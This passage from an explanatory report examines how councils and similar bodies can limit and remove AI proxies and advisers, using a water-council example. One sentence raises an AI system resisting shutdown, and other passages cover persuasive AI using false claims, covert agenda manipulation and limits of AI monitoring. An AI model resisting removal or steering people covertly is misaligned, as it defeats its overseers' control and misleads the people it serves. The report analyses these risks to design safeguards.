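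A ceiling per model deals with copies and their shared mistakes, but it can be unfair to the people the model represents. Suppose 60 of 100 members let the same model vote for them, the other 40 cast their own votes, and no model may have more than a fifth of the votes counted. The model's 60 votes can then count as only 10, so each of its users has a sixth of a vote. A better rule would have the body ask those users to confirm their votes in person once the model reaches its ceiling, and count every confirmed vote in full. The body also has to find out which model each proxy uses, and a developer could get around the ceiling by selling slightly different versions under different names.

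A ceiling per developer covers all those versions, so it is more useful when someone might give every system the same instructions. But the body would need to know which companies are separate. Pocket Network Foundation (2026) describes a similar problem in ERC-8294, a draft standard for checking AI agents. It lets a user require checks from several operators, but the software can only count the operators, not prove they are independent. A ceiling per developer could also miss firms that only run another company's model. The body should apply the ceiling to whoever can change how the system votes, whether that is the developer or the firm running it.

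#### Requiring humans in every decisive coalition

A human requirement may have no effect if the number is too low. Suppose a committee has four people and three AI systems, and needs four votes to pass a proposal. The three systems already need at least one person's support, so requiring one person changes nothing. With a systems and a quota of q, a requirement of h humans adds something only if

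h > q − a

In this committee, h has to be at least 2. If it is 3, a proposal needs votes from a majority of the people. The Global Fund requires a majority in each group, but this rule doesn't give the AI systems the same power to block, so the four people can still pass a proposal by themselves.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), one company's draft rather than an agreed internet standard, offers a way to enforce a similar requirement. Before an AI agent can take a risky action, a set number of people must sign off on that exact action, each with a different key, and none of them may be the person who started it. By default, all the signatures must come within 15 minutes of the first. If any check fails, the approval does not count. Schrock concedes that a signature does not prove the signer understood the action or approved it freely.

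| Limit | Deadlock | Exit | Influence that moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per agent | Almost none | Almost none, since operators can add copies | Little, because copying is easier than lobbying |
| Ceiling per model | Some, if users are slow to confirm their votes | Users may change models or stop voting | The model can advise users who then vote in person |
| Ceiling per developer | More, if a few developers serve most members | A developer may withdraw its service and leave members without proxies | Its systems can still draft proposals and brief members |
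| Humans in every decisive coalition | The most, because absent people can stop everything | Operators may take decisions to a body with no such rule | Systems can flood the people who sign with requests or one-sided advice |

Deadlock is a serious problem when a body makes hundreds of routine decisions, so it makes sense to require human approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse. For all other decisions, the body can set a ceiling on the vote weight of whoever controls the systems.

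The veto formula also helps in choosing that ceiling. A ceiling below q stops one controller from passing proposals alone, and a ceiling of at most W − q denies it a veto. Under the water council's present rules, each condition allows at most 4 votes. One model could then no longer cast all 5 votes of the town and the associations, but it could still have as much power as the company, so the council might prefer a ceiling of 2.

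## Limiting influence that does not come from votes

The water company's AI system has no votes, so a ceiling on AI systems' votes would not affect it. Voting rules don't limit the system's ability to persuade members and draft the options they choose between, or the company's ability to pay for work the council relies on.

### How many votes advisers move

Large investment funds vote at thousands of company meetings a year and can't study every proposal, so many pay proxy advisers for voting recommendations. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the US market, according to the Justice Department.

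Support for a proposal usually falls when ISS recommends voting against it, but shareholders may have disliked the proposal for the same reasons as ISS. The firm made this argument in its own defence in 2012, saying that its policies rest on principles many investors share.

Malenko and Shen (2016) found a way to separate the two explanations. In 2010 and 2011, ISS screened companies before shareholders voted on executive pay. If a company's returns over one year and three years were both below the median for its industry, ISS examined its pay plan closely. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise alike, but the chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10% to 25% between them. Any sudden fall in support at the cutoff therefore came from ISS. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect as:

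effect of a negative recommendation = fall in average support at the cutoff / rise in the chance of a negative recommendation

For example, a fall of 3.75 percentage points divided by 0.15 gives an effect of 25 points, the size Malenko and Shen found. An effect that large means ISS alone could produce dissent above 20%, which is often enough to make a company change its pay practices. In 2012 ISS stopped using the cutoff, and the sudden fall in support disappeared, as expected if ISS caused it.

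The study settles the dispute for pay votes at companies near the cutoff in those two years. *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2013) had earlier put the effect between 5.7 and 25 points. The effect may differ for other kinds of vote. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* reports that ISS supported 15% of environmental proposals in 2025, down from 61% a year earlier. If each negative recommendation moved 25% of the votes, that change would have cut average support by 11 or 12 points. Average support fell by 6 points, from 21% to 15%, but the comparison is rough because the proposals also changed.

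People also disagree about whether shareholders should follow the advice. Malenko and Shen raise the possibility that ISS applied one standard to every company while large shareholders looked at each company's circumstances. Ertimur and colleagues found that advisers did not seem to use a single standard and opposed pay plans more often at companies with poor results and high pay. If the advice is good, a 25-point effect may only mean that clients are using it sensibly.

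ISS had the most influence where many shareholders held small stakes or traded often, and so had little reason to do their own research. A designer should expect AI advice to have the most influence under similar conditions. On the water council, the associations' farmers are more likely than the company to accept a forecast without reading it.

Advice can also influence decisions before anyone votes. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that a significant number of companies changed their pay plans before the vote to avoid a negative recommendation. Share prices fell in response, so the changes may have left shareholders worse off. On the water council, the town might drop a proposal because it expects criticism from the AI system. That influence would not appear in the votes or in the system's written advice.

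### The dispute over advisers, and AI in their place

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects American Investors* (2025) calls the advisers' "outsized influence". The order directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and other agencies to examine the advisers.

The SEC had already lost its most direct power over the firms. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that voting advice is not a "solicitation" of votes, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). Other agencies have since acted. In April 2026 the Department of Labor said that firms advising workplace pension plans may owe the plans' members duties of care and loyalty. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had reassured ISS about competition law,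 though the withdrawal does not establish that ISS broke the law.

Texas and four other states passed laws that require extra disclosure when an adviser recommends a vote against management. Courts have temporarily blocked four of the five laws. The advisers argue, among other things, that the laws discriminate between viewpoints, because advice that favours management doesn't require the extra disclosure. A decision body can avoid this flaw by asking advisers for the same disclosures whichever side they support.

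In his January 2026 speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, complained that proxy advisers had gained influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". He admitted that the SEC's own guidance had helped create the market for them. He also called AI tools a "compelling opportunity" for funds with many votes to cast, ESG Dive reports. But he said that systems able to cast votes themselves should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). His remarks don't bind the Commission.

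Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) quotes Daly as saying that funds could also choose not to vote when voting does little for their clients. Abstaining leaves the decision to shareholders who have studied it. This works less well on the water council, where an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

JPMorgan's asset managers have already replaced proxy advisers with an in-house system, Proxy IQ, for their US votes. It analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). Wells Fargo has replaced ISS with an internal platform. If every large investor built its own system, no single adviser would influence a quarter of the votes. But many of these systems could rely on the same few language models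 and make the same mistakes.

In-house systems may also be harder to study. Malenko and Shen could measure ISS's influence because ISS had published its cutoff, but investors have no obvious reason to publish their systems' rules. Companies can also try to influence these systems. Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* advises companies to consider how AI models could read their disclosures.

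### How persuasive AI is in conversation

An AI system that talks to members could influence them more than one that only sends a recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

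| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

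The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

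In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were asked again, usually about ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. A council that votes an hour after a briefing would feel nearly the full effect, so a delay between the advice and the vote may help.

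### Why a committee may respond differently

Those conversations were private and between strangers, and the participants had nothing at stake in the policy. Committee members have positions to defend and usually know the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was smaller among better-informed people. In a meeting, other members can also correct a false claim, which nobody could do in the experiments. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, caution that getting people to change their votes is very difficult, and that in elections rivals soon adopt any tool that gives one side an advantage.

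The experiments most closely resemble a committee whose members are each briefed alone by an AI system. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose two members of a nine-member committee support a proposal and seven oppose it. If those rates applied and members decided independently, an AI that spoke to each opponent would win a majority 74% of the time. A human with a 29% chance of converting each opponent, the midpoint of the human range, would win one 33% of the time. Nobody has shown that the rates apply to committees, but the example is a good reason to give advice where all members can see it.

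Discussion doesn't always protect a group from an AI's influence. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked individuals and groups to predict, with an AI model's help, whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Tianqi Song and colleagues had each participant discuss social issues with one or several AI agents. Several agents that agreed with one another shifted opinions more than a single agent making the same points. Using several copies of the same AI adviser could therefore add pressure without adding information.

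AI can also influence what a group proposes. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the solutions of people working alone without AI, quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 higher for individuals with AI, and 0.39 higher for pairs with AI. Technical staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. The solutions were more balanced, but a committee that relies on its members to bring different ideas might lose some of that variety.

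The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, gave a language model a more formal role in groups. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The mediators were members of the public, so professionals might have done better. The study shows that AI can help a group find wording it accepts, but the system also selected which wordings the group saw.

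### Controlling the agenda

Someone who controls only the order of votes can sometimes choose the result. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between repairing canals (X), building a reservoir (Y) and rationing water (Z). The members' preferences are:

- Ana prefers X to Y, and Y to Z.
- Ben prefers Y to Z, and Z to X.
- Carla prefers Z to X, and X to Y.

Ana and Carla prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and every option loses to another. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

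| First vote | Second vote | Result if members vote honestly | Result if members plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Winner against Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | Winner against X | X | Z |
| Z against X | Winner against Y | Y | X |

When members vote honestly, the option held back until last always wins. Members who plan ahead can change the result: in the first row, Ana knows that X would lose to Z in the second vote, so she votes for Y, her second choice, and Y wins. But the person who sets the order can still get any of the three results by choosing the right row. That person only needs to know the members' preferences and whether the members plan ahead.

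In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott described how they had arranged their flying club's votes on buying aircraft to produce the fleet they wanted. It worked, and they found similar effects in laboratory committees.

Cycles are uncommon when there are few options. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears about 6% of the time. But someone who also writes the options can look for one that creates a cycle. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if options differ in two or more ways, such as price and river flow, an agenda-setter can usually lead honest voters from any option to almost any other through a series of majority votes. A human secretary would struggle to find such a series, but an AI system that drafts options and knows the members' views could search thousands of drafts for one.

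Leaving an option out is simpler than manipulating the order of votes. If canal repairs would beat each of the two alternatives head-to-head, they will win in any order as long as people vote honestly, but they can't win if the draft omits them. An AI system that omitted them would be exercising the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

A system that only summarises papers can have a similar effect. If its summary describes rationing as impractical, members may drop the option themselves. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had about 2,600 people write about social issues, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Users' opinions moved towards that side, and most users did not notice the bias.

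The best protection against options being left off the agenda is a right to add them, and US shareholders may be about to lose part of theirs. Under the current federal rule, shareholders with enough stock can make a company put a proposal to a vote, according to Ballotpedia. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave that right to state law and companies' own documents. It would also let management use shareholders' proxies more freely on proposals missing from the company's papers, unless a shareholder opts out. Shareholders made fewer proposals in 2026, but average support rose to 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). The drop in proposals is therefore poor evidence that shareholders have lost interest in adding to the agenda.

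### Funding without a vote

The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, roughly $830 million in 2022 and 2023. That was about a tenth of WHO's income and more than almost any government gave. The foundation has no vote in WHO's assembly, where only member states can vote.

The foundation earmarks most of its gifts for particular programmes, especially polio eradication. Many governments earmark their gifts too, and for years membership dues made up less than a fifth of WHO's budget. In 2014 Margaret Chan, then its director-general, said that donors' interests drove her budget. Still, member states adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, before the foundation existed, so heavy spending on polio doesn't prove that the foundation changed WHO's priorities.

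Earmarked money changes priorities only when it exceeds what the body would have spent on that purpose anyway. Suppose the water council has £300,000 in dues, and the company gives £200,000 for river forecasting. If the council would have spent £200,000 of the combined £500,000 on forecasting anyway, the condition changes nothing. If it would have spent only £50,000, the condition moves £150,000 from canal repairs and other work to forecasting. A body that collects little in dues has little of its own money to shift to other work to offset such a condition.

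In 2016, WHO adopted rules for working with foundations, companies, charities and universities. It checks who funds and controls each organisation, publishes the details in a register, and refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries. Organisations in "official relations" with WHO, a status the Gates Foundation gained in 2017, can attend its governing meetings and speak but not vote. The rules make funders easier to see but do not cap any donor's share of the budget. Member states acted more directly in 2022 by agreeing to raise their dues in stages to cover half of the core budget.

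The supplier of an AI system can gain influence by offering it free or below cost. If the water council dismissed its hydrologist because the supplier's forecasts were free, it would have no independent way to check them, and the supplier could later threaten to withdraw them. The council should pay for any system it relies on, or at least keep a working alternative. If it accepts gifts, it can cap each donor's share and put the money into a common fund with no conditions attached.

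### Which safeguards work

Most tests of safeguards on AI advice involve individuals rather than committees.

| Safeguard | Have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|
| Members record a view before seeing advice | Yes, with individuals |
| Two independent advisers | Yes, with individuals |
| Limits on the length and speed of advice | Yes, in one-to-one conversations |
| Disclosure of the operator and instructions | Partly: labels and warnings, but not the instructions themselves |
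| A right to add options | The theory is strong, but the AI experiments described here did not test it |
| A register of lobbying contacts | Not in these experiments, though governments have long used registers |
| Recusal | Not in these experiments, though boards have long used it |

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays were less likely to follow AI advice if they recorded their own view first, even when the advice was right. People who record a view first can still be swayed. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked about 300 Americans to act as mayors and divide a city's money among four services, once before discussing it with a chatbot and once after. When the chatbot leaned left or right, their budgets moved the same way, whichever party they supported. A body should have members record their views first where accepting bad advice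 would do more damage than rejecting good advice.

In experiments by Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024), people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's were less likely to accept wrong advice from the AI but more likely to reject right advice. Letting people choose when to ask another person for an opinion sometimes prevented the increase in rejected right advice. If the second adviser is also an AI, it needs different data and a different model, or the two may agree because they share a mistake.

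Disclosure does little to protect the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and warnings about bias did not help the people in Williams-Ceci's experiments. Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain and colleagues (2005) paid human advisers more when their clients overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers whose clients knew about this conflict of interest exaggerated more, and the clients did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because it gives auditors and rival members something to check. The system's instructions are the most useful thing to disclose, since they could reveal that the operator told it to persuade.

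Lobbying registers could work better for AI systems than for people, because an operator can log every message its system sends, while a lobbyist's lunch with a councillor leaves no transcript. The register should also cover the operator's staff, or operators will have them do the private persuasion instead.

Recusal has to cover more for an adviser than for a voting member. A director with a conflict of interest can leave the room and not vote, but an adviser without a vote must also stay out of drafting and briefing. On the water council, the company has an interest in every proposal about the river, so excluding its system from all of them would leave the council without the forecasts it wanted.

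The council instead keeps the system and limits how it advises. Each of the two guardians writes down an estimate of the river's flow before opening the system's forecast. For proposals that would lower the river, a hydrologist paid from members' dues prepares a separate forecast. The system may make at most twelve factual claims about a proposal, each with its source, so the guardians can check all of them. It answers questions only in writing, and every member sees the answers. Any member can add an option until a week before the meeting. Members then rank all the options on one ballot, so no one can choose the order of votes. If the rankings form a cycle, the council draws lots among the options in it.

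## Assigning responsibility and keeping the power to remove

Suppose the town and the three users' associations on the water council let AI proxies vote on their behalf. The proxies cast their 5 votes to postpone repairs to a dam, the company votes against postponing, and the dam fails in the spring. Each member gave its proxy sensible instructions, and each supplier tested its system. No person chose to postpone the repairs, and nobody can punish the proxies.

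### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In List's definition, which he takes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a gap arises when an agent that nobody treats as responsible does harm, and no one else is fully responsible for it, but a person who did the same thing would have been.

Organisations produced gaps in responsibility long before AI did. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody faced legal responsibility in proportion to the deaths, because the law depended on finding guilty individuals and the whole organisation had failed. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, through its assets or its licence to operate.

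That remedy does not work on the proxies because they have no assets, so the farmers below the dam have to turn to the people involved with the proxies. List thinks people are responsible for a system's actions only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. The associations' chairs authorised the proxies and the suppliers designed them, but their combined blame may be less than we would give one person who had cast all five votes.

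The responsibility gap may be smaller than it looks. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A chair who gives a vote on dam safety to a system she cannot predict is putting other people's farms at risk, and she can be held responsible for that.

Responsibility for a vote also differs from responsibility for an accident. The law rarely makes councillors pay for an honest vote that turns out badly, but voters expect them to give reasons and may remove them from office. A decision-making body therefore needs someone who can explain each vote and lose their position over it, as well as someone who can pay.

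### List's condition and a reply to it

List argues that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or someone has taken on liability for them. A moral agent, in his sense, can judge what is right and act on that judgement. To be responsible for a choice, it also needs the relevant information and control over what it does.

Engineers could write moral rules into a system, which makes its behaviour easier to check, but nobody has managed to write a complete set. They could instead train it on examples of good decisions. This may copy human judgement better, but the system's behaviour is harder to check. Where neither works, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does, even if they were not at fault.

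*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, disputes both halves of the condition. It argues that a medical system that diagnoses more accurately than doctors would save lives even if it could not reason about ethics, and regulators could still withdraw it if it became dangerous. The responsibility gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so strict liability holds someone liable for a wrong that was not fully theirs. Company directors, by contrast, at least agreed to their role. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate victims without blaming anyone.

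The first objection is persuasive for a council, which has no good way to test whether a system is a moral agent but can stop using the system. The second is weaker. Nobody has to put an AI system on a council, so the council can make accepting liability a condition of entry, and an operator who finds the terms unfair can stay out. The reply already includes a response to this answer, which is that someone must still be a fair choice for the role. On a council, the operator who asked for the seat and the member whose vote the system casts are both fair choices.

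Insurance alone would compensate the farmers but give nobody a reason to check the next vote. The council could pay them quickly from a fund, then recover the money from any operator or member who broke the mandate.

### What agency law offers, and where it fails

The law has long had rules for people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies those rules to AI, along with economists' theory of the same relationship.

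Agents must stay within their authority and must sometimes ask when their instructions are unclear. The duty of loyalty forbids them to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. They must disclose facts the principal would want to know, including their own breaches. Normally, they may pass work to a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal.

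The duty of loyalty matters when one supplier runs both the company's system and an association's proxy. The supplier is then working for both sides of the same dispute, perhaps without the association knowing, and a council could easily miss this. Kolt raises the possibility of presuming that an AI system is disloyal until it shows how its actions served its user. The council could apply this presumption whenever a supplier's clients vote on opposite sides. Disclosure is harder to enforce, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows".

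Principals use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to make human agents keep these duties. Kolt finds problems with all three for AI.

Bonuses and fines motivate people because people want money, but they would not motivate an AI system unless someone built it to value money. A system with its own savings to protect would then have the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong fault, because an AI system often fails when a task is too unfamiliar or too hard, whereas a disloyal director knows what the shareholders want and does something else.

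Monitoring is difficult when a system acts faster and more often than people can follow. People also struggle to check a system chosen because it outperforms them, and AI monitors can have the same faults as the systems they watch. These problems are less serious for a council that votes a few dozen times a year. The council can also require an AI delegate to keep fuller records than any human delegate would, although Kolt warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decided.

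A human agent can face dismissal, legal penalties or a ruined reputation, but only dismissal directly affects an AI system. Kolt warns that even dismissal may be too disruptive when important work depends on the system, and that it may fail if the system can resist shutdown. The power to remove an AI system matters more than the power to remove a human agent because the governing body has fewer alternatives.

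### Whether AI systems should be legal persons

Another way to fill the gap would be to make AI systems legal persons, so that they could own money and courts could order them to pay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes an instrumental reason for doing this, that it simplifies business and liability, from an inherent one, that the system matters morally. Most proposals for limited personhood rely on the instrumental reason.

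Critics of legal personhood for AI systems object that these systems are not conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) replies that companies, trusts and states are not conscious either, yet the law lets them make contracts and holds them liable for debts. This reply answers one objection to personhood, but does not show that personhood would help anyone harmed by an AI system.

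In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause. The Commission and other EU advisory bodies later rejected AI personhood, according to *Operational Agency* (2026).

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, revived the idea in June 2026 when he announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and run without human shareholders, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be left to hold accountable, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei answered that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

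Each of Milei's remedies has a weakness. A fine is useless if the corporation owns little, and if a court dissolves the corporation, whoever controls the software could start another. But his bill is more cautious than his description of it. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. If those requirements survive, the promoter will have to pay what the corporation can't, and the corporation's personhood will add little.

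Critics also fear "responsibility laundering", in which people hide behind a system that takes the blame. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) attributes this argument to Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, and notes that people have already misused companies this way.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a July 2026 article that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for assigning responsibility (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). For two thousand years, she argues, non-human legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this because they can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

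Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines on three kinds of deployment: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or neither can be identified. All five doctrines fail in the last case because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood would not help, since it gives the agent a legal name but no representative, assets or means of stopping it. She instead proposes rules like those for aircraft and ships, including registration, proof that someone can pay, and a power to suspend the activity. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) similarly proposes a registry of agents whose highest tier requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent does harm.

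A decision body has an easier task than a regulator because it can refuse any system whose operator it cannot identify. Doing so excludes Rajagopalan's hardest case, and the body does not need AI personhood.

Idaho and Utah have laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to *Beyond Tools and Persons*. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" and declare that they are not conscious, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. It would also bar them from serving as company directors. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. A statute can settle who counts as a legal person but not whether something is conscious. These measures also leave open who is responsible for an AI system's actions.

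Legal personhood would matter most to boards in places that let companies serve as directors, such as Britain. It would not help an AI system become a director in Delaware or under Kazakhstan's companies act, because both allow only natural persons to serve.

### How limits on American companies wore away

Limited personhood is safe only if the limits last. American states once placed tight limits on companies, and most of those limits have gone.

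In the early nineteenth century, a company usually needed its own act of the state legislature, called a charter. The charter set out what the company could do, such as build a particular bridge, and often set an end date. Many states also reserved the right to change or cancel charters. This system encouraged bribery and favouritism, so states gradually let anyone form a company by filing standard papers. This was fairer, but legislators no longer considered whether each new company should exist.

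States then competed for companies. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners controlled most American oil refining. New Jersey had recently let companies own shares in other companies, and in 1899 Standard Oil regrouped under a New Jersey company. Ohio kept its legal power over Ohio companies but could no longer use it to break up the combination. When New Jersey tightened its laws in 1913, businesses turned to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, looser ones. Charters now usually last forever and allow any lawful business.

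In 1907, after a scandal over insurance companies' donations, Congress banned companies from contributing to federal election campaigns. In 1947 it extended the ban to independent spending, which is money companies spend on campaigning themselves instead of giving it to a candidate. In *Citizens United* in 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by five votes to four, ruling that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. Companies still cannot give money directly to federal candidates, but Congress cannot restore the ban on independent spending by ordinary law because the ruling rests on the Constitution.

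In 2025 a Montana group led by Jeff Mangan, formerly the state's campaign finance regulator, proposed getting around the Citizens United decision by redefining corporate powers to exclude election spending. The theory is that states create companies and decide what powers they have, so a company without the power to spend on elections has no right to do so. Opponents can reply that a state may not require companies to give up free speech in order to exist. Montana's Supreme Court kept the first version off the ballot in early 2026 because it combined several constitutional changes in one vote, and supporters drafted another. Hawaii's legislators considered a similar measure that year. The US Supreme Court, which struck down Montana's older ban on corporate election spending in 2012, has not yet ruled on the theory.

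AI operators could also move between jurisdictions, and Argentina already hopes to attract them. The history of political spending is a reason to be careful about granting rights to AI systems. List asks whether free-speech rights like those in *Citizens United* should extend to AI systems, and the Institute for Family Studies notes that defendants in American chatbot lawsuits already raise free-speech defences. A decision body should therefore describe an AI system's role as a permission that the body may withdraw, and state that past renewals do not create a right to future ones.

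### When removal stays legal but becomes impractical

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and this dependence has helped keep institutions responsive to people. As AI systems take over the work, institutions will need people less. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and organisations that refuse lose out to competitors. Power in one area also spreads to others, as when a firm that needs few workers spends its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it.

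On this account, removal could stay legal long after it has become impractical. The water council could vote to end its system's role at any meeting. But if its hydrologist has left, its records are in a format only the system can read, and neighbouring councils use the same supplier, members may vote to keep the system even though none of them trusts it.

Some AI safety researchers reply that faithful systems would warn their users about this and help them prevent it. That would help, but each system serves its own user, and Kolt points out that loyalty to one user can harm others. Every council member could have a faithful proxy, and the council could still lose its ability to work without the proxies.

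Another objection is that people can keep political power after institutions stop needing their work, as pensioners do in most democracies. However, workers who expect to retire have a reason to protect pensioners. That protection might weaken if hardly anyone's work were needed.

The argument is easier to test in one council than in a whole society, because nobody knows how much of an institution's responsiveness comes from needing people. A council can practically remove a system if it can restore the system's work before the next decision that depends on it. Suppose the council sets river flows every month. If its hydrologist can take over forecasting within three weeks, the council can remove the system. If it would need six months to recruit a hydrologist, it would have to make about six decisions without a forecast, so it would probably keep the system.

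### Rules for removal

#### A named person for each vote

Before an AI proxy votes, the body should record the name of a person who answers for that vote. For an association's proxy, that person would be the association's chair. The Albanian Constitutional Court takes a similar view of officials who use AI.

Naming someone as responsible for an agent's vote is useless if that person has no control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a machine's failure despite having little control over it. The responsible person should therefore be able to read the proposal, change the vote before it counts and explain it afterwards. The rules should also limit how many votes one person may answer for, because someone who answers for 300 in an eight-hour day has only about a minute and a half for each.

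#### Expiry unless renewed

An agent's role should end on a fixed date unless the body votes to renew it. The First Bank of the United States had a 20-year charter. In 1811 the House of Representatives rejected renewal by 65 votes to 64, the Senate tied, and the vice president voted against the bank. Its opponents needed to win only one chamber. To close a bank with a permanent charter, they would have needed both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

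Software can enforce expiry without anyone having to act. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), each agent holds a digital credential, and every system that checks credentials refuses an agent whose credential has expired or that has failed to check in on time. The check-in requirement would stop a proxy whose principal had forgotten it. The design also prevents agents with unclear ownership from being registered.

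Expiry dates can become a formality, so the body should require a short written case for each renewal.

#### Suspension by a minority

A majority may be happy with a system that harms a few members, so a minority should be able to suspend it. Because suspension is temporary, it should require fewer votes than removal. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can signal a problem, and the line stops unless someone solves it in time.

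On the water council, either guardian or any two members other than the company could suspend the system until the next meeting. The others could then lift the suspension by majority vote, and nobody could suspend the system again for the same reason without new evidence. Someone might still suspend the system just before a vote to hide an unwelcome forecast. The council can prevent this by delaying any decision that needs the forecast until its hydrologist supplies one.

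When a proxy is suspended, its principal can still vote in person. Suspending the company, however, would take away 4 votes, so the council should do that only for a serious breach and after a hearing. The rule therefore suits AI systems better than organisations.

#### No say over its own status

Neither an agent nor its operator should vote on the agent's appointment, suspension or removal. Similarly, Delaware law bars a company from voting shares that it holds in itself, because its managers could use them to stay in power.

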